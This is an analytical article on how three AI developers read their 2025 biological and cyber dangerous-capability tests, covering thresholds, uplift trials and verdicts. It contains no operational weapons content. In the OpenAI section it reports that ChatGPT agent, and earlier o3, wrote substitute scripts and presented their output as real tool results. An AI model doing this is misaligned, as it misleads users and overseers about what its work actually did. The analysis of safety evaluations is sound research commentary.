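# How AI developers drew different conclusions from similar dangerous-capability tests in 2025

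## What the tests measure and what a threshold decides

AI developers run dangerous-capability tests on their own models, usually before release, to find out how much a model could help someone do serious harm. In 2025 three of the leading developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), tested their models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Across the three companies, the models generally did well on tests of single skills and did worse on tests of a whole attack, or failed them. Yet the companies described where their models stood in different words, and by the end of the year one had reached a clearly different conclusion about biology.

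The tests exist because of commitments the companies made in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each document names kinds of severe harm, sets a capability threshold for each, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, describes other options. A threshold could be based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the risk itself, which is the real concern but hard to estimate reliably. Capability is a compromise between the two and has become the usual choice in cybersecurity. Its drawback is that it can't be observed directly and has to be tested for.

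### Stages, components and whole projects

No company can test a real biological attack, so developers divide it into stages and examine them separately. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) divides a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) divides a cyberattack into seven: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain. Google DeepMind applied its seven stages to more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what each stage cost the attackers, and the company estimated how much of that work AI might automate.

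A component test covers one skill or piece of knowledge that such a project would need. OpenAI, for example, gives its models 108 laboratory protocols, each with a planted error, and asks how to fix each protocol. The usual component test in cybersecurity is a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

An end-to-end test checks whether a model, or a person using it, can carry a simulated project through all its stages. OpenAI uses a "cyber range", an imitation computer network in which the model must make a plan, exploit several weaknesses and link them together to reach a goal. In Anthropic's biological equivalent, described in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only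 basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

That trial is end-to-end only on paper, because nobody handled any material. Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world, where hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence also matter. The line between the two kinds of test is blurry elsewhere too. Anthropic describes its "long-form virology tasks" as end-to-end, but they cover only acquiring a pathogen, which is well short of a complete attack.

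Anthropic's trial measures uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with a stated alternative. The result depends heavily on the alternative. Anthropic compares the model with the tools available in 2023. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares its model with not using generative AI, although the experts who probed that model compared it with web searches. Uplift also looks different depending on whether it is given as a ratio or a difference. A person whose chance of success rises from 2% to 6% has threefold uplift and a gain of four percentage points. A rise from 30% to 60% is only twofold uplift, but it adds 30 points.

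### Why ten good scores need not make a finished project

Suppose a project has ten steps, and a person with a model's help gets through each step 90% of the time. Ten component tests would then give ten scores of 90%, which looks like mastery. Now suppose that the steps are independent, so that success at one step leaves the chance of success at the next unchanged. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

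0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The project fails about two times in three. To finish it half the time, the person would need a success rate of a little over 93% on every step, and to finish it nine times in ten, about 99%.

A model can do well on component tests and poorly on end-to-end ones simply because the success rates of the individual steps multiply. This component/end-to-end gap can also close quickly. When the success rate on each of ten steps rises from 90% to 99%, which looks like a small final gain on a chart of component scores, the success rate for the whole project rises from 35% to 90%.

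Real steps are not independent, though, and without that assumption the ten scores are consistent with any completion rate from zero to 90%. The rate is 90% if the failures all fall in the same attempts, for example because one plan in ten is hopeless from the start. It is zero if every attempt fails at some step, with the failures spread evenly across the ten steps.

If the person notices each failure and can repeat the step once, with no penalty and the same chance of success as before, the chance of completing each step rises to 99% and that of completing the project to about 90%. An attacker can often repeat a step in a computer network with little time or effort, but a mistake in a laboratory may cause a long delay. Experts who examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought its errors could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

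Some tests allow retries. Google DeepMind makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. With 200 independent attempts, a challenge that the model solves 1% of the time has an 87% chance of counting as solved. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model can ever do something, but it doesn't measure per-step reliability, so the scores are not suitable for the multiplication above.

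Human help also matters because a person can notice a wrong answer or supply the one piece that the model lacks. On OpenAI's cyber range, ChatGPT agent failed when given only the goal, failed again with a rough plan added, and succeeded when part of the solution was already written. A model's failure without help is therefore weak evidence about what it could do with a skilled person. Google DeepMind similarly noted in August 2025 that its tests of autonomous hacking could not rule out significant help to human attackers in phases that the tests left out.

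A bottleneck, Google DeepMind's term for a step that is both complex and crucial to the attack, has the opposite effect. If nine steps each have a 90% chance of success and a tenth has a 5% chance, the average is 81.5%, but the chance of completing all ten is about 2%. Retrying helps if success at the tenth step is a matter of luck, since twelve independent tries would get through it 46% of the time. It doesn't help if the person cannot buy a necessary material or lacks a manual skill that no written answer conveys. An average over many component tests can therefore mislead, which is why developers put so much work into finding the bottlenecks.

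### From scores to verdicts

Developers use capability thresholds to turn this uncertain evidence into decisions about safeguards. Anthropic requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two aims for these safeguards, making the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and preventing theft of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. OpenAI's corresponding level is High capability, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets a critical capability level (CCL) for each kind of risk. A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold, but crossing it changes the protections the company must have in place.

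Because the threshold determines which safeguards a model needs, the capability tests have to measure what the model can do without them. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run many of their tests on "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in evaluations. A low score on a rule-out evaluation shows that a model is below a threshold, but a high score proves nothing by itself. Component tests work well as rule-out evaluations because the knowledge they cover is, as Google DeepMind says of its multiple-choice questions, necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A model without that knowledge is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to cause it. A rule-in evaluation is a harder test, often a trial with human participants. Anthropic would treat a high score on it as evidence that the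 model has crossed the threshold.

A single test can have both a rule-out and a rule-in threshold. On the long-form virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Scores in between require more evaluation.

Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, which become less useful as models improve and start to pass them. When a model passes, the developer loses a reason to be confident that it is safe but has not shown that it is dangerous. Rule-in tests could show that, but they are slower and harder to run, so a developer can easily have a model that passes the rule-out tests before it has any rule-in results. Low scores are not conclusive either. OpenAI warns that its evaluations give a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, more time or further training might draw out more. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that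 a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that it remains unclear which combination would.

The possible verdicts run roughly in order of concern:

- Ruled out: the developer is confident that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic decided this about ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller sibling of Claude Opus 4.
- Early warning: the model has reached a lower mark. Google DeepMind calls this mark an alert threshold, and it warns that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests.
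- Cannot rule out: the evidence no longer shows that the model is below the threshold, and does not show that it is above.
- Treated as crossed: the developer applies the threshold's safeguards without having established that the model has crossed it. This is a precautionary designation.
- Crossed: the developer concludes that the model has the capability.

A model can be both "cannot rule out" and "treated as crossed", because the first describes the evidence and the second describes the company's response. Anthropic's policy links the two by requiring the higher safeguards both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Google DeepMind has a formal designation for cases where it cannot rule out that a model is at a CCL, and it commits to "mitigate accordingly".

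### Five decisions in 2025

The table gives the verdicts on biology only. "Biological threshold" is shorthand, because Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's also covers chemical weapons. The date for Claude Opus 4 is the date of Anthropic's announcement, as reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025).

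| Date in 2025 | Model | Developer | Verdict on the biological threshold | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Cannot rule out; treated as crossed | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Treated as crossed, without definitive evidence | Those for High capability, as a precaution |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google DeepMind | Early warning reached; cannot rule out the CCL | Additional mitigations, as a precaution |
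| August | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Treated as crossed, without definitive evidence | Those for High capability |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Ruled out; early warning not reached | Mitigations continued, as a precaution |

No row in the table has the verdict "crossed". From May to August the three companies were in much the same position, though they worded it differently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote that they could not rule out that their models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence of the capability, but it did not claim to have ruled it out, and it put the safeguards in place anyway.

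The three developers' conclusions did not clearly diverge until November, when Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical capability level (CCL) or the alert threshold below it. The company also reported that, after further analysis, it had ruled out the possibility that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro was the newer model, and its scores on multiple-choice biology tests had held steady or risen. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in September, between its summer and November assessments. The question is why it could rule out in November what all three developers had been unable to rule out in the summer, when their test results looked so similar.

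## Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and a threshold it could not rule out

Anthropic made the earliest of the five decisions, and it had partly made it before the test results were in. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before the Claude 4 pair, Anthropic judged that model sufficiently far below the ASL-3 threshold. But it saw some improvement on weapons-related practice tasks, and it expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After that launch, it decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before a model might require them, and it expected to need practice running and improving them.

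This meant Anthropic needed less evidence from its tests of Claude Opus 4 to apply the safeguards. Its policy lets it apply them without evidence that a model is dangerous, but requires evidence that the model is safe before going without them. A score just on the safe side of a threshold may not be enough. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3.

The people who decided also saw more scores than the public did. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training, including some with no safety training. Its capability report included the scores from every snapshot, while most of the published scores are for the released model. One internal team wrote the report and a second team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision.

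### The planning trial

The trial in which groups drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon came closest to measuring the threshold, because it tested what people could do with the model. Anthropic recruited the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. They could use any software but got no hints about how to use it. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

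The control group, working without Claude, averaged 25% ± 13%. The group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divides each Claude group's average by the control group's to get "total uplift", which came to 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. (The rounded averages give 1.68 and 2.52.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53× on the same rubric.

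For this trial, Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, while uplift of 5× or more, or "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic said the result was close enough that it could not rule out ASL-3.

The apparent inconsistency is explained by how close the result was to the mark. With a control average of 25%, uplift of 2.8× corresponds to a score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group was seven points short of it. An even smaller change in the control average would have closed the gap. If it had been 22.5%, the same Opus 4 score would have given exactly 2.8×. In a control group of eight to ten people, one participant scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

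The upper mark has a stranger problem. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that no group could reach it if scores stop at 100%:

5 × 25% = 125%

A perfect plan from every participant would have given only 100 ÷ 25 = 4×. Reaching 5× would require either a control-group average of 20% or less or a rubric that allows scores above 100%. Anthropic doesn't give the range of possible scores.

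The alternative mark of 0.8 is no help. Anthropic doesn't define "raw uplift". If it means the simple difference between the two averages, the Claude group would have needed 25 + 80 = 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that it might instead be the gain divided by the assisted group's score. Writing *a* for the assisted score and *c* for the control score, that is

(*a* − *c*) / *a* = 1 − *c*/*a*

which equals 0.8 exactly when *a* is five times *c*. On that reading the two marks are one mark in different units, and both are out of reach. With this control group, then, the trial could never have ruled ASL-3 in. It could only rule ASL-3 out or leave the matter open, so the mark at 2.8× was the only one that could affect the verdict.

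Nor does the trial settle which side of 2.8× the model was on. Anthropic doesn't explain what its ± figures stand for. They could describe how much individual participants differed, or how uncertain the average is, and these are very different things in a small group. Taking each range at its ends gives the widest possible spread:

- lowest ratio: (63 − 13) / (25 + 13) = 50 / 38 ≈ 1.3×
- highest ratio: (63 + 13) / (25 − 13) = 76 / 12 ≈ 6.3×

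The first is well within the acceptable range, and the second is past the mark for significant additional risk. This spread exaggerates the uncertainty, because reaching either end would require both averages to be off by the full amount in opposite directions. If ± is instead the standard deviation, the typical distance of one participant's score from the group's average, then the average of a group of nine is uncertain by about 13 / √9 ≈ 4.3 points. The same calculation then gives a range from 2.0× to 3.3×, which is much narrower but still includes 2.8×.

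However, every participant in the trial, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical failure, so even a plan that scored 63% would fail. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published in September, reported that participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. The model therefore helped people get closer to a working plan, but nobody produced one. This is the gap between component and end-to-end performance, seen in a trial with human participants.

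How reassuring the failures are depends partly on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic quotes its policy as covering significant help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons, so help with any one of these could be enough. The system card describes help to "create/obtain and deploy" them, which sounds more like help with the whole project. A plan that fails at one step is better evidence of safety under the second wording than the first.

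### Results from the other tests

Anthropic ran several other tests for ASL-3. The table sets the published results against the marks that Anthropic had chosen.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable at 2.8× or less; significant added risk at 5× or more | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long-form virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.8 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
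| Long-form virology task 2 | Same | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Expert baseline, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| General laboratory biology, four tasks | Human level on all four | Nearing human level on three | Human level or better on three |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA design | Complete design for at least one of ten agents | None | None |

The long-form virology tasks gave the most worrying results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above Anthropic's mark for ruling ASL-3 in, and 0.72 on the second, in the middle range that calls for more evaluation. Anthropic wrote that the results increased its level of concern, but it did not conclude from the first score that the model had crossed the threshold. Most of the improvement over earlier models came from the design part of the tasks, not the laboratory protocols.

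These scores also reflect the model's best attempts. Anthropic reports the first as a "max of 5" and the second as "pass@5", which usually means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a pass@5 score of 0.72 requires a success rate of only about 22.5% per attempt, since 1 − 0.775⁵ ≈ 0.72. Sonnet 4's 0.635 requires about 18%. The two models may have been closer on that task than the table suggests. Best-of-five scoring is fair only if the user could tell the good attempt from the bad ones.

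The virology troubleshooting test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of difficult questions about laboratory problems, many with images. Anthropic used the hardest version and set its threshold at the expert baseline. Opus 4 beat the experts, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had cleared, so Anthropic called the test saturated. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, because the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%. Anthropic is right that a test can no longer rule a model out once every new model passes it. But Ho and Berg are right that scores on this test had plenty of room to rise, so it could still show how fast models were improving.

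The general laboratory questions come from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. Opus 4 matched or beat people on three of its four parts but did substantially worse than they did at interpreting figures. Anthropic's threshold for this test required human-level performance on all four, so the model fell below it. Anthropic ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools, which a real user might well have.

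The results on the knowledge questions, by contrast, suggest less risk. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic compared the models' answers with those of human experts from the summer of 2024. The cutoff was matching or beating the experts on more than 80% of the questions. Each Claude 4 model beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and an earlier Claude model. But Anthropic considers the scoring unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. The cutoff is also very high for a threshold about novices, since a model could greatly help someone with a basic science degree long before it matched specialists on 80% of the questions.

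The DNA-design test, also from SecureBio, requires a model to produce a design that would work and would also get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies use. Every model met one requirement or the other in some designs, but none met both in the same design.

Anthropic also relied on expert judgement. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models, including versions without safeguards, and wrote a report instead of giving a score. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding in the real world. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Outsiders cannot check that remark, but Anthropic seems to have given it weight, since it cites the remark in both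 the system card and its report on the ASL-3 safeguards.

Together, these results support "cannot rule out" fairly well. One score was above a rule-in mark, one was in the middle zone, the trial result was close to its limit, and the experts were worried about parts of the process. The knowledge questions, the DNA test and the critical failures were evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold, which is why Anthropic did not say that it had.

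### What Anthropic did rule out

Anthropic ran the same tests on Claude Sonnet 4 and released it under the lower standard, ASL-2. Yet by Anthropic's marks, the two models fell in different bands on only one row of the table, the first virology task. Both were in the acceptable band on the planning trial and in the middle zone on the second virology task. Both beat the expert virologists, and both fell short of the marks on the remaining tests.

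Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough in the relevant capabilities to need ASL-3, mainly because its results were close to Sonnet 3.7's and well below Opus 4's. Its uplift was 1.70×, compared with 1.53× for Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Deloitte's testers found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. On the virology troubleshooting test, it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7.

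That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it has weak points. Sonnet 4's virology scores of 0.55 and 0.635 were above the rule-out mark of 0.5. Anthropic wrote that the model remained below the *rule-in* mark, which is true but much weaker than saying it was below the rule-out mark. Under Anthropic's own scheme, a score between the two marks requires additional evaluation. The trial and the expert testing could count as that evaluation, though Anthropic doesn't say so. Participants in the trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the result.

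The 21-point gap between the two groups in the trial is also less certain than it looks, because readers cannot tell whether the ± figures are standard errors or standard deviations. If they are standard errors, meaning the typical chance error in each average, the chance error in the difference is √(13² + 11²) ≈ 17 points, which is not much smaller than the gap. If they are standard deviations, the chance error is about a third as large and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The case for treating the two models differently would then be considerably stronger.

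Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level up, ASL-4. In biology, that level covers models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, for example to design new weapons. Anthropic again argued largely that the model resembled Sonnet 3.7. On questions about creative but harmless biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, against 0.41 ± 0.1 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.37 ± 0.08 for Sonnet 4. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks, and Anthropic found that some of the high scores came from answers the models could recall or look up. An outside expert who spent two days with Opus 4 found it about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards.

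Opus 4's score on the creative questions rises from 0.45 to 0.81 if only the best of its 30 answers to each question counts. Anthropic used the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was correct. That is a good reason, but Anthropic doesn't explain why it scored the virology tasks more generously. Perhaps a user could check those answers more easily, or Anthropic was being cautious about the nearer threshold. The choice of scoring method matters about as much as the choice of mark, and here it pushed the model towards ASL-3 and away from ASL-4.

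Clearing each model by comparing it with the last one can let a model cross a threshold unnoticed, because each step is small. Anthropic warns of this "frog-boiling effect" on the creative questions, so it does not treat those scores as a strong argument against ASL-4. It doesn't apply the warning to Sonnet 4, but a model slightly better than a predecessor that was just below the threshold could be over it.

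### Whether the tests support the decision

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, criticizes Anthropic for publishing many scores and thresholds without explaining what most of the thresholds mean or which tests its decision depends on. He calls the thresholds for the planning trial and the knowledge questions "absurd". He also notes that Anthropic had declared the LAB-Bench test saturated for Sonnet 3.7, meaning it could no longer rule anything out, but didn't mention this when it reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold.

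Stein-Perlman mainly criticizes Anthropic's decision to clear Sonnet 4. Anthropic repeatedly observes that Sonnet 4 is less capable than Opus 4, but as he says, this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. If Opus 4 is well over the threshold, a weaker model could be over it too.

Ho and Berg are more sceptical about the danger. They reviewed the biological tests of eight developers and concluded that the tests are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Outsiders cannot tell what a score of 63% means because Deloitte's rubric is unpublished. The trials also leave out manual skill and hardly test access to a suitable laboratory. Yet Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests make the risk plausible and cannot exclude it, which is all the policy requires. They also credit Anthropic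 with publishing a concrete threshold for most of its tests, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not done. Because Anthropic published both numbers, critics can point out that 5 × 25% is 125%.

I mean the verdicts to be judged separately here, because poor tests hurt them unequally.

 

Ruling out a dangerous capability takes stronger evidence than saying it cannot be ruled out, which means only that the evidence is inconclusive. The flaws in Anthropic's tests therefore matter little for its decision about Opus 4 but weaken its decision about Sonnet 4. They also cast some doubt on the earlier clearance of Sonnet 3.7, which had outperformed the same expert virologists.

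Anthropic answers the charge that it had not proved its case by saying that its policy lets it "deploy a model under a higher standard than we are sure is needed". Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know for sure that the model was risky, but wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not tell whether the risk was there.

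In the same interview, Kaplan went further than the system card, saying the company's modelling suggested it might be possible to make something like COVID, or a more dangerous flu, with Claude Opus 4's help. Anthropic mentions using a probabilistic model to translate test scores into real-world uplift, but gives no details. That step may well have mattered more to the decision than any of the published scores.

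The reply is convincing as a defence of the safeguards. If Anthropic applied them unnecessarily, the drawbacks were modest. The main new protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful biological information. Anthropic expected them to require a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate questions by mistake. It also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Leaving the safeguards off a model that needed them could have caused far greater harm, which nobody could have undone.

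Eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic made that standard somewhat easier to meet. The amended policy no longer required security to withstand sophisticated insiders, whereas the earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision.

But this reply makes the decision less informative. If a company may apply ASL-3 without being sure that a model needs it, outsiders can infer little about how dangerous Opus 4 is from its ASL-3 safeguards. The scores and the experts' findings are better evidence.

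Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Improved written tests would probably not be enough to show that, because the largest uncertainty is about what happens in a laboratory. Anthropic reports that experts generally agree that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words, is important, but that some think its importance as a barrier may be overstated.

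In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in a real laboratory, giving some participants a version of Claude and others only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, even those without Claude, which left little room for Claude to improve the results. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people suppose. With eight participants and fairly basic protocols, the pilot is weak evidence either way. By September 2025 Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum to test whether AI can bring non-experts up to expert level in laboratory work.

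## OpenAI: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 treated as High capability in biology

Eight weeks after Anthropic announced ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and do multi-step research. OpenAI relied more on the trend across a series of its models, whereas Anthropic had relied on results that were close to its thresholds.

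In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised in April, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT.

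OpenAI first runs automated tests, for which it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, meaning scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. It can add slower "deep dives", such as probing by experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then weighs all the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The framework lists three options for the group: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include treating a model as over the threshold without settling whether it is.

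### The cumulative argument

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) covers a research tool that runs on an early version of the company's o3 model. It warned that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of High capability, because they might soon give a novice real help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI repeated the warning in April, when it released o3 and the smaller o4-mini. It found that both models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and it expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". The Safety Advisory Group still placed both models below High.

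In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that the company expected upcoming models to reach High. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level.

ChatGPT agent followed a month later. OpenAI called its improvement over earlier models incremental, but those models were already close to the High threshold. The company argued that each recent increase might look minor by itself, but "collectively, we believe that steps like these can move the model across" the threshold.

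Suppose that scores on a test rise by two points with each release and that the test has a margin of error of four points. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will see no clear change five times in a row, although the fifth model scores ten points above the starting point. The developer would miss a threshold anywhere in that range. Anthropic had warned of this "frog-boiling effect", and OpenAI based a decision on it.

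The argument also fits OpenAI's definition of High, which compares a model with the tools of 2021. The rating therefore depends on the total improvement since then, regardless of how much a model improves on the one before it.

But the argument that small gains add up doesn't show which model crossed the High threshold. It would have applied equally well to o3 in April, since OpenAI already thought in February that its models were close to crossing it. The argument also assumes there were gains to add up, and scores on some of OpenAI's own tests barely rose.

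### What ChatGPT agent scored

The three main tests with human comparisons are all component tests.

| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent | Earlier models shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | Average human score, 40% | Above, but no higher than earlier models | Above, including GPT-4o |
| Laboratory protocols, 108 open-ended questions | Median expert, 42%; expert consensus, 54% | Below both, but the highest of any model | Below both |
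| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert, 63%; expert consensus, 80% | Between the two | Between the two |

We can learn very little about ChatGPT agent from the virology result. GPT-4o, a much weaker model, had already scored above the human average, so passing that average could not be the reason OpenAI reached a new verdict.

The tacit-knowledge questions cover things that people usually learn from colleagues or from their own failed experiments. A model that passes the 63% mark has done better than about four in five of the PhD experts who took the test. Passing is less alarming than that comparison suggests, because the older models had also passed and multiple-choice questions let a model recognise an answer that it might not have produced unprompted. When the models had to write out how to fix a faulty protocol, they all scored below the median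 of 19 PhD scientists.

A score below the median expert is not very reassuring either. A novice with the tools of 2021 had no median PhD scientist to consult, so a model that performs worse than one could still help a great deal. The definition of High compares a novice with the model to the same novice without it, and none of the three tests measures that difference.

OpenAI also asked outside specialists to examine ChatGPT agent. Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tried a helpful-only version and rated it about equal to o3 on most tasks, but better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. From a benchmark of very hard biology questions, they picked ten that depend on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually gets wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

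Ten questions is a small sample. If ChatGPT agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance of getting each question right, it would still have got four or more right about 5% of the time. Choosing questions that o3 usually fails also biases the comparison against o3. On the 15 hardest virology questions that SecureBio tried, ChatGPT agent failed just as o3 had. It scored below o3 on two other benchmarks, but the product seemed to change during testing and began answering after about 15 seconds instead of working through long searches, so those scores probably understate its ability.

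SecureBio's virologists were more worried that they could "stack" tasks, asking for background, experimental design and practical help in a single request, more effectively than with earlier models. This matters for the component/end-to-end gap, because a user who can get help with several stages at once has fewer of them to connect alone. But when the model couldn't install a piece of biological design software, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's results, which would hurt a user relying on it in this way. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

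Seven more experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version and rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They judged it close to a specialist on knowledge and troubleshooting questions. It was weaker on agentic tasks, in which it had to act through software over several steps. OpenAI thought incomplete responses and technical glitches, which engineers can often fix, might partly explain this.

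The experts expected the largest benefit for graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced user. OpenAI's definition of a novice is closer to the undergraduate than to the graduate student, so the experts' clearest finding concerns people more skilled than the novices covered by the High threshold. However, the experts warned that the real threat was "a resourceful novice" who was willing to persist. OpenAI also built its safeguards to cover help for experts, although the threshold concerns only novices.

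To test for Critical, the level above High, OpenAI asked specialists from the company Signature Science whether the model could help design a new kind of threat. The specialists rated none of their sessions as Critical and found that the model gave no significant uplift over existing resources.

### A study with novices, run on the protected product

OpenAI ran a controlled study with novices and reported it among the tests of ChatGPT agent's safeguards, because the participants used a version with its protections on.

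A contractor recruited people with technical backgrounds outside biology. After practicing with ChatGPT agent for at least a day, each person took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions, one about a toxin and one about a bacterium. They could use search engines but no AI chatbot for the first quiz they took, and could use ChatGPT agent for the second.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
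|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations, and found no sign of one. Smaller effects are another matter. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, so the margin on the difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the toxin quiz this gives

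√(4.3² + 7.9²) ≈ 9.0

and the gain of 5.8 points could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. For the bacterium quiz the range runs from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11. Everyone also used ChatGPT agent second, so practice or tiredness could have shifted the results.

OpenAI cited the study as evidence that novices could not gather dangerous information bit by bit through harmless-looking questions. That conclusion seems too strong. The study suggests that a large gain in one hour is unlikely, but by OpenAI's own account, an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

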